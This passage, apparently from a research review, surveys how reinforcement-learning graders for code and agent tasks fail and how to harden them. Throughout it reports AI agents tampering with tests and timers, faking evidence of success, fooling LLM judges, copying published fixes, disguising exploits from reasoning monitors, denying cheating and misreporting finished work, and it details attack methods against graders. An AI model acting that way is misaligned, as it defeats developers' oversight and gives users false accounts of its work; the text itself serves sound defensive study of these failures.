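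Zhang and colleagues found no such benefit in their SWE-Gym study. They added tests against wrong patches to 143 of 512 training tasks, then trained a 9-billion-parameter model three times with the added tests and three times without. The scores on two held-out benchmarks changed by −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between runs. The new tests had caught only a quarter of the wrong patches, and the benchmarks' own tests can accept wrong patches too, so a real improvement might not have shown up.

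These results are compatible because Liu and colleagues selected only tasks with weak tests and repaired all of them, which changed a much larger part of the reward. But they ran each version only once, and a second pair of runs could give a smaller difference. On current evidence, leaky tests probably do little harm when wrong programs earn a small and varied part of the reward, and more when most tasks have the same weakness.

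Removing false negatives had a clearer effect. Training on tasks that had passed Zhang and colleagues' audit, instead of a comparable sample of the original tasks, raised scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points over three runs. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved did not work, because GRPO already learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails. The harm comes from tasks where some attempts happen to pass the unreasonable test, and a filter based on success rates keeps those tasks.

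In one such task, the issue called for a warning without specifying its wording, but one test required the developers' exact sentence. All eight attempts added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, while four others failed only that test. Training therefore rewarded the policy for guessing the wording.

Researchers still disagree about which error to prioritise. Gupta and Joshi note that some advise minimising false positives and others advise maximising J, which gives both errors equal weight. *Rate or Fate?* favours caution about false positives at equal J. In SWE-Gym, however, false negatives affected more than half of the tasks, and removing them produced the only detectable improvement. Developers probably need to measure both rates on their own tasks before choosing which to reduce.

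### Why training scores cannot reveal the errors

In all of these experiments, the researchers had a second way to judge correctness. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show why a developer needs one. Let p be the share of answers that a verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). Its rate of change is

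(1 − q) × p′ − p × q′

where p′ and q′ are the rates at which p and q change. Accuracy therefore falls while the reward rises whenever p × q′ is larger than (1 − q) × p′ and p′ is positive. For example, if a grader first accepts 40% of median programs, a quarter of them wrong, then 30% of the programs are correct. If it later accepts 60% but three-fifths of those are wrong, only 24% are correct.

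Training can increase q in two ways. Training on accepted wrong answers makes the policy more likely to produce similar ones, and this effect grows with their share. Training on correct answers can also make wrong ones more likely. For example, learning to sort the list makes the policy more likely to write both the correct median program and the one that omits the even-length case.

If a grader accepts 60 programs, the training record contains the same scores and policy updates whether all 60 are correct or only 24 are. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor that uses only this record can reliably detect the errors, however complete the record is. The proof assumes that the monitor has no outside knowledge of the task, so it doesn't apply to a person who sees an empty reply and knows that it can't be a solution.

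They also trained a small language model on a task designed to produce the problem. The model had to replace a string of digits, the verifier checked only the last two, and the prompt contained a wrong answer with the correct last two digits. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% of its answers were correct. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to make the kinds of errors they found less likely, accuracy reached 95.2%. On real software tasks, such checks would take more resources and would contain errors.

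### Weak specifications in formal verification

A proof can cover every input, which no set of tests can do. In formal verification, a developer writes a specification that states what must be true of a program's input (the preconditions) and its output (the postconditions). A program verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the specification. No such proof exists for the median program that doesn't handle inputs of even length.

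A proof guarantees only that the program meets its specification. If a policy can edit the specification, it can make the faulty median program provably correct by adding the precondition that the list has odd length. It could weaken the postcondition to "the result lies between the smallest and largest numbers", which a program could satisfy by returning the first element. The policy can also insert an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof.

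Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, built a training system that audits for these changes. One check extracts the specification from the submitted program and requires it to match the original exactly. The other looks for unproved assumptions and for instructions that exclude code from verification. The score is

s = Ω + 2V − A − 3B

where Ω is the weighted share of the required proof steps that the verifier could complete, from 0 to 1. V is 1 if the whole program verifies honestly, A is 1 if the specification has changed, and B is 1 if the submission assumes something it should prove. The next table shows the resulting order, including a fixed penalty for submitting nothing.

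| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should show | −2 or lower |

A dishonest proof thus always scores below an honest failure. The system also counts the required steps before the policy starts, so the policy can't raise Ω by choosing easier things to prove.

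With this reward, the policy went from solving and verifying 66.1% of unseen programming tasks in the Dafny language to 93.5%. With a pass/fail reward, it reached 71.0%. This comparison measures the value of partial credit and doesn't isolate the audit's contribution.

The audit protects the task's original specification, even if that specification is incomplete. Ma and colleagues also trained on tasks based on real Python projects, in which the policy proves a simplified model of the code correct. Such a proof does not establish that a patch to the real code works. On unseen tasks of this kind, the policy produced verified programs every time. When it also had to write the patch for the real project, 72.5% of its patches passed the project's hidden tests, up from 59.6% before training.

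Mathematical proofs have the same weakness. As Gupta and Joshi explain, a proof checker such as Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. They cite an audit that reported 4,833 possible faults in five benchmarks and proved 398 of them mechanically. Some statements were so weak that proving them meant nothing. Others were impossible to prove, so even a solver who understood the intended problem would have failed.

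## Attacks on the grader itself

A policy can also raise its score by interfering with the grader, without changing what its program returns. Execution grounding depends on the tests, the recorded outputs and the scoring rule staying fixed, but these are files and running programs, often on the same machine as the submission. AI agents have especially wide access because their tasks often require them to install software, edit files and start programs on the machine that the grader later inspects.

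The table shows five classes of attack, applied to the median program that returns 3 for the list 4, 1, 3, 2 instead of the expected 2.5.

| Target | What the policy does |
|---|---|
| Tests or scoring program | Changes the expected answer from 2.5 to 3 |
| Evidence the grader looks for | Writes its own report that every test passed |
| Measurement | Interferes with the grader's clock, if the task also rewards speed |
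| Answers within reach | Copies a correct program left in the project's history |
| Learned judge inside the grader | Adds text that persuades the judge to accept the 3 |

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the problem more finely. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, they identify eight recurring flaws from past incidents and turn them into a checklist for benchmark designers.

### Altered tests and faked evidence

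The most direct attack changes the tests or the code that scores them. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples, deleting the tests that fail and replacing part of the grader while it runs. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) notes that when success on a machine-learning task depends on a single test score, an agent can also raise that score by compromising the evaluation code instead of improving its model.

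In terminal tasks, which an agent solves by typing commands, the grader often inspects the state of the machine afterwards. It might check that a package is installed or that a process is running. An agent can fake these signs without doing the work.

In one task that Zeng and colleagues describe, agents had to set up a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. Agents found three ways to pass without doing so: installing empty packages with the required names, starting a dummy process that looked like the display server, or replacing the program that reports resolutions with one that printed the expected text. A fix that blocks one of these attacks may leave the other two open.

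Some graders check even less. One searched a service's configuration for a line that would make the service wait for a disk. The agent passed by adding the line as a comment, which has no effect. The grader ran a command, but the command only searched text, so it was as easy to fool as a judge that accepts the comment "handles all cases" as true.

Another task asked for a script that copies a disk image. The agent's script gave the original file a second name instead of making an independent copy. The grader confirmed only that a file existed under the new name and that its contents matched the original. Cases like this overlap with weak test coverage, because one more check would have caught the problem.

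### Interference with timing

KernelBench is a set of tasks in which a model writes programs for graphics processors. A program must give correct results and run faster than a reference version. The grader computes

speed-up = running time of the reference / running time of the submission

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction. The original grader read the time from an ordinary Python function, which the submission could replace. If the replacement always returns zero, the submission appears to take no time and its measured speed-up is infinite.

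The other attack slowed down the reference program. An attacking model that could read the grader's code made the reference do useless work before each timed run, so the grader reported a speed-up of 93,862 times even though the submission didn't need to be fast.

The attacker models that could not read the grader's code did not find this attack in 49 attempts at the same task. But that result is compatible with a success rate as high as 6% per attempt, at the 95% confidence level, and a policy in training may attempt a task many more than 49 times.

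### Answers within reach

An agent can also look for the answer instead of attacking the grader. Software tasks taken from real projects are prone to this because the developers have already published the fix. Zhong and colleagues cite agents on SWE-bench that searched a project's version history for the fix. In their own audit, agents on several tasks read the answers from unprotected files. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) includes a subtler version, in which an agent can infer the answer from metadata near the task.

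A copied fix is correct, so the grader isn't wrong about the program, but the score overstates what the policy can do by itself. Training on that score would reinforce searching for existing fixes, which doesn't help with unsolved problems.

More tests can't detect the copying, because the program's outputs are right. The developer has to block the agent's access to the answer or examine how the agent worked.

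### A learned judge inside the grader

In the clearest example of an attack on a judge inside a larger grader, the policy trained on *Gaia2* learned to fool an LLM judge with strings of code. *Gaia2*'s agents work in a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. The grader checks each action that changes something against a reference list. A script checks exact values, such as which email the agent answered, and the judge checks free text.

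On the search tasks where the attack worked, the script can confirm little beyond the fact that the agent sent a message, so the verdict depends almost entirely on the judge. In one task, the agent had to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. The judge accepted a message that was conditional template code and never named anyone.

The grader's accuracy on ordinary records is weak evidence that it can withstand such attacks. On 450 records that people had labelled, 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct, compared with 53% for an LLM judge working alone. But the records came from various models that had not trained against the grader. The researchers also tested the grader with edited versions of the reference actions, but *Gaia2* acknowledges that such tests catch only the behaviour their designers expect.

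The researchers repaired the verifier by adding a style check to every task, and they report that this prevented further gaming in later experiments. The style check also relies on an LLM reading text that the agent wrote, so in a longer run the agent might find a message that passes both checks. *Gaia2* doesn't give the rate of false acceptances before or after the repair.

### Two counts of exploitable tasks

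Two papers from 2026 measured how many graders an agent could fool. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 terminal tasks from five collections and told them to pass each task without solving it. The models could not see the grader's code. An LLM judge then read every run that passed to separate hacks from honest solutions.

| | Zhong and colleagues, June | Zeng and colleagues, October |
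|---|---|---|
| Tasks examined | 1,968 | 1,860 |
| Runs that passed | 4,848 | 4,848 |
| Runs the judge marked as hacks | 3,632 | 3,632 |
| Tasks with at least one hack | 323 (16%) | 409 (22%) |
| – in SETA, a set of generated tasks | 238 | 238 |
| – in the Terminal-Bench family | 85 | 171 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 only | 13 of 89 (15%) | 47 of 89 (53%) |

The two papers almost certainly describe the same attacks, because they used the same models and report identical numbers of runs and hacks. The increase probably arose because the same 3,632 hacks were assigned to tasks differently, not because attackers improved or graders got worse between June and October.

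The Terminal-Bench collections overlap, and both papers removed duplicates before counting. If the June count included shared tasks only under an older collection, its figure for Terminal-Bench 2.0 would be too low. But that can't fully explain the difference, because moving tasks between collections doesn't change the total for the family, which doubled.

Zeng and colleagues do not explain the change in their account of the audit. All six June researchers also worked on the October paper, so the later figures are probably a correction, but the estimate for Terminal-Bench 2.0 remains uncertain.

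The judge's positive verdicts look reliable. The researchers manually checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed hack and found no errors. They do not report a similar check of the runs that the judge cleared, so the counts may miss some hacks.

Both counts are probably also too low, because stronger attackers find more. In a later experiment, Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 attack the original graders of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. It fooled 87% of them without seeing their code and all of them with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro fooled 37% without the code and 95% with it. The researchers chose tasks that a weaker model could solve honestly, so the rates may differ on harder ones. Hiding the code still gave some protection, but much less against the stronger model.

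### What agents do during training

The researchers asked for hacks in all of these tests, so the results show what is possible rather than what agents usually do. *The Verification Horizon* provides evidence on how agents behave during training. The Qwen Team used an automated review to look for suspicious behaviour in one model's attempts at software tasks. The most common suspicious behaviour was the overfitting to visible tests described earlier, which appeared in 30% of attempts, and the table lists the other six. The success rate across all attempts was 60.0%.

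| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Success rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the grading software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Writing a patch with the grader in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |

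The team calls these behaviours "hacking-susceptible" because they could lead to an unearned pass. The review didn't establish that they did so in each case. An agent might search a project's history for ordinary reasons, as a human developer would.

Only retrieving a solution is associated with a clearly higher success rate. The team had already removed later commits, which could contain the fix, from the projects' histories, and had turned off network access on tasks that didn't need it. This probably explains why searching the history didn't help. The low success rates for tampering are harder to interpret, because the protections may have worked or agents may have tampered mainly when they were already failing.

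Tampering can also be harmful in training even if its success rate is low. Attempts that tampered with the grading software make up 8.25% × 41.47% / 59.99%, or about 5.7%, of all successes. Attempts that retrieved a solution make up about 5.2%. Reinforcement learning makes the whole of a successful attempt more likely, including any tampering that didn't help it succeed.

The Qwen Team then added a filter for faulty tasks and a monitor that reviewed the agent's actions. On three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of tasks resolved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate resolved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are shares of the same attempts, the total fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer who looked only at the total would have concluded that the changes made the agent worse.

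### How often finished models cheat

Cheating rates for finished models vary widely with the model, the task and the definition of cheating. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that OpenAI's o3 gamed the score in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Thaman tested 13 models on tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and at least one Claude model had an exploit rate of zero.

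In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on five models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks. Each task hid a string of characters that the model had to find by breaking into a simulated system. The institute counted a run as cheating if the model went beyond the task's scope or broke its rules, for instance by searching the internet for a published solution, attacking a system that wasn't a target or probing the evaluation software for the answer.

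All five models tried to cheat in some runs. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, including failed attempts. In one run, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to complete it and eventually ran code that contacted outside internet services, which set off a security alert.

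*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked, so asking them was an unreliable way to detect it. Reading their written reasoning also missed some cases.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found higher rates on similar tasks. The study ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37% of the passes involved cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

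Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under that prompt, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure. An instruction can therefore change which attack a developer must guard against. In four models, a prompt against cheating seemed to increase it. But each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so small changes for a single model may be due to chance.

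Similar behaviour occurs in ordinary use, where there may be no grader. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in around 2%. In one session, the agent deleted a failing test it had not managed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete.

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic appear to cheat much less. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests, including one for reward hacking. The test has 25 scenarios, and a model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheats. In the table, the figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the others come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

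| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences at the top of the table are uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Sol. The gap between these models and the two at the bottom is far too large to be explained by the small number of scenarios.

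Gray Swan's definition also covers more than attacks on a grader. It includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crossing a boundary along the way. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using. Because the definition is this broad, the overall rates don't show how often each model tampered with a scorer.

Few of these results come from the same tasks, so they can't establish how fast cheating has declined. They do show that how often a model cheats can differ widely from how well it can cheat. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs in Gray Swan's ordinary scenarios, but succeeded in 69.9% of its attempts when Zeng and colleagues told it to fool the Terminal-Bench graders without seeing the graders' code. A developer choosing a model may care most about the first rate, but the second matters more for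 a grader that will supply rewards in training, because training can make a rare successful attack common.

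## Hardening the grader by repeated attack and repair

Developers can search for such attacks themselves before training begins, repair the weaknesses they find, and then attack the repaired grader. Each repair must still let honest solutions pass, because rejecting everything would block every attack but make the grader useless.

### Comparing a loose checker with a strict one

Fuzzing tests a program by feeding it many altered inputs to find the ones it mishandles. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to graders for arithmetic, tool calls and short Python programs. A script altered answers in known ways and ran two checkers on each answer, a loose checker with common bugs and a stricter checker. If the loose checker accepted an answer that the strict one rejected, there was likely a bug.

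Suppose a program meant to compute a median prints "2.5" but returns nothing. A checker that accepts printed text as an answer would pass it, while one that compares the returned value would not.

Ray added the strict checks one at a time and measured the false positive rate after each. These are the results for code.

| Checker | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|
| Accepts printed text and runs only the visible tests | 55% |
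| Requires the right return value | 26% |
| Also runs hidden tests | 0% |

For arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer lowered the rate from 83% to 23%. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no difference, and then tightening the numerical tolerance lowered the rate to zero. Developers can use this kind of breakdown to see which repairs matter most, although the result depends on the order of the checks and the mix of altered answers.

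The tasks were simple ones, such as adding numbers or reversing a string, and Ray planted the bugs, so the rates don't show how common such bugs are in practice. The strict checker also defines what counts as a bug, and a fault that both checkers share produces no disagreement between them. The code answers in this test included no correct programs, so a checker that rejected everything would also have scored 0%. In a separate test, the strict checker accepted all four correct programs, but a sample that small is compatible with it rejecting more than half of correct programs in general.

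Ray also tried two open-source checkers for mathematics. One accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All 10 contained the right number but didn't mark it as the final answer, which some tasks might allow. The other checker accepted none. Ray describes the difference as a trade-off between strictness and the range of formats accepted, but both checkers accepted all 40 correct answers, so the stricter one had no disadvantage here.

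Bugs of this kind are easy to find without seeing the code. A random search through a fixed list of answer templates, with access only to the score, fooled the loose arithmetic and tool-call checkers within four tries in all 100 trials.

### The hacker-fixer loop

A fuzzer tries only the alterations that someone has programmed into it. Zhong and colleagues instead had a language model invent attacks, a second model repair the grader, and a third check the repairs. They call these the hacker, the fixer and the solver. For each task, the loop works as follows:

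1. The solver attempts the task with the original grader. If it fails four times, the researchers drop the task.
2. The hacker tries to earn full score without doing the task. It gets three attempts and can read summaries of its earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop stops and labels the grader robust.
3. The fixer reads the record of a successful attack and edits a copy of the grader to block it.
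4. The solver attempts the task honestly with the edited grader. If it passes, the edit is kept. Otherwise the fixer tries again, using the record of the solver's failure.
5. The loop returns to step 2, for up to ten rounds of attack.

The loop's hacker can read the grader's code in all but the last rounds, although a policy in training normally can't. This access is meant to help a weak model find flaws that a stronger one might find without the code. Tasks that use the same grading software share repairs through a common pool.

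Gemini 3 Flash ran the loop, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the repaired graders without seeing their code. It received a description of a published exploit in some attacks and no hint in others.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, known attacks that succeeded | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, attacks without a hint that succeeded | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest attempts that passed | 98% | 98% |
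| Terminal-Bench, known attacks that succeeded | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench, attacks without a hint that succeeded | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench, honest attempts that passed | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench figures come from one task, which the researchers consider representative because all the KernelBench tasks they hardened share a grader. Sharing repairs is especially useful for these tasks, and the final grader for this one combined repairs from 13 others. The researchers also generated the attacks only once and rescored them against each version of the grader, so the attacker never learned which attempts had worked, whereas a policy in training receives a score after every attempt and can adapt.

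On Terminal-Bench, the published attacks mostly interfere with software that the grader relies on, and they remained effective. The strongest still succeeded 73% of the time, down from 87%. Some tasks can't be repaired. In one, the agent has to overwrite a file securely before deleting it, but the grader has no access to the underlying disk, so it can't detect whether the file was overwritten or just deleted.

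### Repairs that reject honest work

On Terminal-Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell by 11 percentage points, although the paper concludes that the loop preserves solver performance. In one task, agents had to debug a statistical model, and some faked the signs that it had converged. The fixer added a test that compared the model's gradients with a reference. This blocked the fakes but also rejected honest solutions that had legitimately changed the quantity being minimised.

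A worse failure occurred on KernelBench, where the researchers had saved money by using a stored reference solution instead of a solver model. The task's instructions demonstrate PyTorch's standard method for loading custom graphics code, but the reference solution never used it. The fixer blocked this method along with the attacks, so the reference solution still passed. The final grader rejected every honest solution from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

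The researchers then showed the fixer one of the rejected solutions and asked for the smallest edit to the grader that would let the solution pass. With that edit, the grader accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Claude's, and still blocked every attack. The table above uses this corrected version.

The same correction had a very different effect on the grader from round five, raising Gemini's success rate without a hint from 0% to 61%. The uncorrected grader had therefore been blocking attacks mainly by rejecting almost everything. An attack success rate means little unless the honest pass rate is reported with it.

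The shared pool made this mistake harder to remove. In round 11, the fixer happened to test an honest solution of the kind being blocked, noticed the problem and corrected it. Over the next two rounds, it copied the faulty repair back from the pool.

### Grading in a separate sandbox

Many attacks that survived on Terminal-Bench work because the agent and the grader share a machine. In their October 2026 successor to the loop, Zeng and colleagues separate the two before any repairs begin. A script runs the reference solution in a disposable copy of the environment and lists the files it changes. When an agent finishes a task, the system copies only those files into a fresh sandbox and runs the grader there.

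This protects the channel that reports the result, which is one of the conditions for execution grounding. But the list of files can also be a weakness. A list that is too broad may let altered software into the sandbox, and one that is too narrow may omit files an honest solution needs. The fixer can therefore edit the list as well as the grader.

Every repair must now pass three checks. A model checks that it doesn't weaken the tests or change the task, the system replays saved honest solutions, and a new solver attempts the task without hints. On one task, all 11 saved solutions passed after a repair, but the new solver wrote a program that needed a file missing from the list. The system rejected the repair, and the fixer then added the file.

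The relatively weak GPT-5.6 Luna ran this loop for up to 15 rounds on each Terminal-Bench task, at an average cost of about $1.45 per task. Three stronger models then attacked the graders of 102 tasks, with three attempts per task in each condition. The table gives the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

| | Original grader | Separate sandbox | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without a hint | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
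| Attack with descriptions of published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with sight of the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation accounts for most of the improvement against published exploits, which mainly involve tampering on a shared machine. When the researchers ran the loop without separation, these attacks still succeeded 82.0% of the time. Separation does little against an attacker that can read the code, because such an attacker can submit files that pass the grader's checks without doing the task.

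The 63.1% means that most of the repaired graders still have weaknesses that a strong model can exploit once it knows what they check. At least one of the three informed attempts succeeded on 73 of the 102 tasks. Much of the protection against attacks without a hint therefore comes from keeping the grader's code secret. A benchmark with a public grader lacks this protection, and it may weaken during training, because a model can gradually learn from thousands of scores what the grader rewards.

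The successful attacks made without a hint were concentrated on a few tasks. If every attempt on every task had a 12.1% chance of success, three attempts per task would have fooled the grader at least once on about 32% of tasks, but they did so on only 17.6% (18 tasks). On those 18 tasks, about two in three attempts succeeded. A policy could quickly learn such reliable exploits, but a developer could also find and remove these tasks fairly easily.

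More rounds helped, with diminishing returns. The success rate of informed attacks fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in two rounds, to 67.0% after ten and to 63.1% after fifteen. When the loop's own hacker couldn't read the grader's code, the final rate was 91.2%. Removing the three checks on repairs reduced the final attack success rate to 57.5%, but honest success also fell, to 71.2%.

The researchers also tried collecting up to 15 attacks on each grader and repairing it once. With the same checks on repairs, informed attacks then succeeded 83.3% of the time. Repeated repair did better but cost about six times as much, so some of its advantage may come from the larger budget.

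Results on KernelBench qualify the earlier 0%. After GPT-5.6 Terra hardened the grader, Claude Opus 5's attacks never succeeded when it couldn't see the code, but 81.1% succeeded when it could.

On one KernelBench task, computing the mean of a large array, the hacker changed its attacks as the fixer repaired the grader. The hacker first altered the saved correct answers, then read them, and later changed the reference program. After the fixer blocked all three, the hacker gave correct answers only while the grader was checking them and skipped the work during timing. The fixer made the grader check the timed answers too, so the hacker stored one correct answer and reused it. After the fixer gave every timed run a new input, the hacker failed three times and the loop labelled the grader robust. Claude Opus 5 then fooled the grader by moving the work to a processor that the timer didn't measure.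 The label "robust" therefore means only that one model failed to find an attack within its budget.

Zeng and colleagues chose the 102 tasks partly because Luna could hack them, so the results are better evidence of how much the repairs help than of how many graders are vulnerable.

### Monitoring how the answer was obtained

A separate sandbox can't stop an agent from copying a published fix. The monitor in *The Verification Horizon* looks for such shortcuts during training. It records the agent's commands, network access, version-control operations, and file reads and edits, then compares them with a list of suspicious patterns. If an attempt matches a high-risk pattern, training penalizes the tokens involved.

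The Qwen Team updates the list throughout training. After each interval, a reviewing agent reads a sample of the current policy's attempts, focusing on those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. It looks for new kinds of shortcuts, and the team adds any recurring ones to the list.

The reported fall in gamed successes, from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rise in clean successes both depend on the same monitor used in training. The paper counts an attempt that passes the tests as gamed if it triggers the monitor and as clean if it doesn't. Since training penalises whatever triggers the monitor, the policy could have produced both changes either by working honestly or by finding shortcuts that the monitor misses. The monitor may also have flagged some honest attempts, which would make the original problem look worse than it was.

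One way to distinguish these explanations would be to have people review a random sample of the successful attempts without knowing which ones the monitor had flagged.

### Penalising attempts or repairing the grader

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared several responses to gaming. They built 256 software tasks whose graders had eight kinds of deliberate weakness, and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on them for 160 steps. The policy had first learned from 8,000 honest examples and 3,000 examples of gaming, so it could already exploit graders. A hidden auditor, separate from the graders, recorded which attempts were truly correct, but the methods below did not use its verdicts in training.

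A penalty changes the reward for an attempt to

reward = r × (1 − M)

where r is the grader's score and M is 1 if the monitor flags the attempt and 0 otherwise. If M depends on the policy's written reasoning, the policy can earn the full reward for the same exploit by describing it differently.

Lu and colleagues avoid this incentive by leaving the reward at r, even for an attempt they detect, and repairing the grader for later attempts. After the repair, the exploit scores 0, and training on any GRPO group that contains both the exploit and a correct solution makes the exploit less likely.

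A repair agent based on Qwen3-32B writes the patches while training continues. Each patch must leave the task unchanged, block the detected exploit, and still accept either a reference solution or earlier solutions that passed without raising suspicion. The system then tries the same repair on similar tasks.

The table gives the results. The last two columns are for 120 new tasks with unrepaired graders.

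| Response to gaming | Gamed attempts in training | Gamed attempts on new tasks | New tasks solved at least once in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.90% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Penalty, monitor reads reasoning and code | 39.55% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Penalty, monitor reads only code | 0.25% | 0.0% | 39.2% |
| Penalty, based on execution evidence | 0.14% | 0.0% | 38.3% |
| Remove flagged tasks | 44.62% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
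| Ignore flagged attempts | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Repair graders and share the repairs | 0.06% | 0.0% | 46.7% |

The penalty based on reasoning failed because the policy learned to disguise its exploits. After step 67, the monitor caught fewer than 1% of them. Removing flagged tasks also failed, because it left only five tasks in the training set.

The other penalties worked well, so the main lesson is to detect gaming from evidence that the policy can't easily explain away. Repair adds a smaller improvement. Training with repair solved ten more of the 120 new tasks than training with the penalty based on the same execution evidence, and eight more than ignoring flagged attempts. The researchers report that both differences are statistically significant, but they tested variation between tasks, not between training runs. The 20 runs covered nearly as many methods and settings, so the order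 of the best few methods could change if the training were repeated.

Lu and colleagues also argue that false alarms do no harm. If the detector flags an honest solution, a patch would have to reject it while accepting the reference, which is impossible if all honest solutions behave alike in the tests. The faulty KernelBench repair is a counterexample to that assumption, because it accepted the reference but rejected honest solutions that used a different method.

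### Design rules for new graders

Developers can avoid some repairs by assuming, when they design the grader, that submitted code may be hostile. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) did this in *Multi-step SWE* for a benchmark of 69 long software projects. Each project has 5 to 15 steps, and the agent builds on its own earlier code at every step. The table summarises their main rules.

| Risk | Rule |
|---|---|
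| The submission contains a doctored executable | Rebuild the program from its source code |
| The submitted code changes its score or reads the answers | Grade in a separate container, and run the code without permission to access either |
| The program stores expected outputs | Generate new inputs during grading, or modify public tests |
| The program prevents tests from running | Give no credit if the build fails, tests are missing or grading runs out of time |
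| The program changes a setting without doing the work | Inspect the running system instead of its configuration files |

The researchers also attacked their own graders during development. After each successful attack, they added a check and tested it against both the attack and the reference solutions. In one case, a program stored its outputs and returned them when the same inputs came up again. The grader measured a speed-up of 194 times for this program, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The researchers fixed this by making the grader change the inputs on every timed call.

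Testing a new check only on reference solutions risks repeating the KernelBench failure. *Multi-step SWE* reduces this risk by grading mainly a program's external behaviour, so that honest solutions can differ internally, and by having experts compare every instruction with its grader. The paper gives examples of attacks that the final graders block but doesn't report an overall attack success rate, so it is unclear how well the rules work together.

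### Whether graders must change as policies improve

The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as policies become more capable, so verification must "co-evolve with the generator". On this view, a grader stops being useful when the policy learns to exploit it or when every attempt passes, and developers must then rebuild it to make further progress.

This is well supported for complex software tasks. Claude Opus 5 fooled graders that a weaker model could no longer break, and on the KernelBench task described above, the hacker kept finding new kinds of attack after earlier ones were blocked. Lu and colleagues report that repairing graders during training worked better than repairing them once beforehand. But they planted the weaknesses themselves, so their experiment doesn't show how often new ones appear in ordinary training. The Qwen Team's main experiment compares training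 with and without the monitor, so it can't show how much the updates to the monitor's list contributed.

The claim is too strong as a universal rule. A correct answer key for arithmetic doesn't become wrong when the policy improves, although the tasks may become too easy to teach it anything. The Qwen Team also cites Rice's theorem, which states that no single procedure can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for every program. The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is correct, and it doesn't depend on how capable the policy is.

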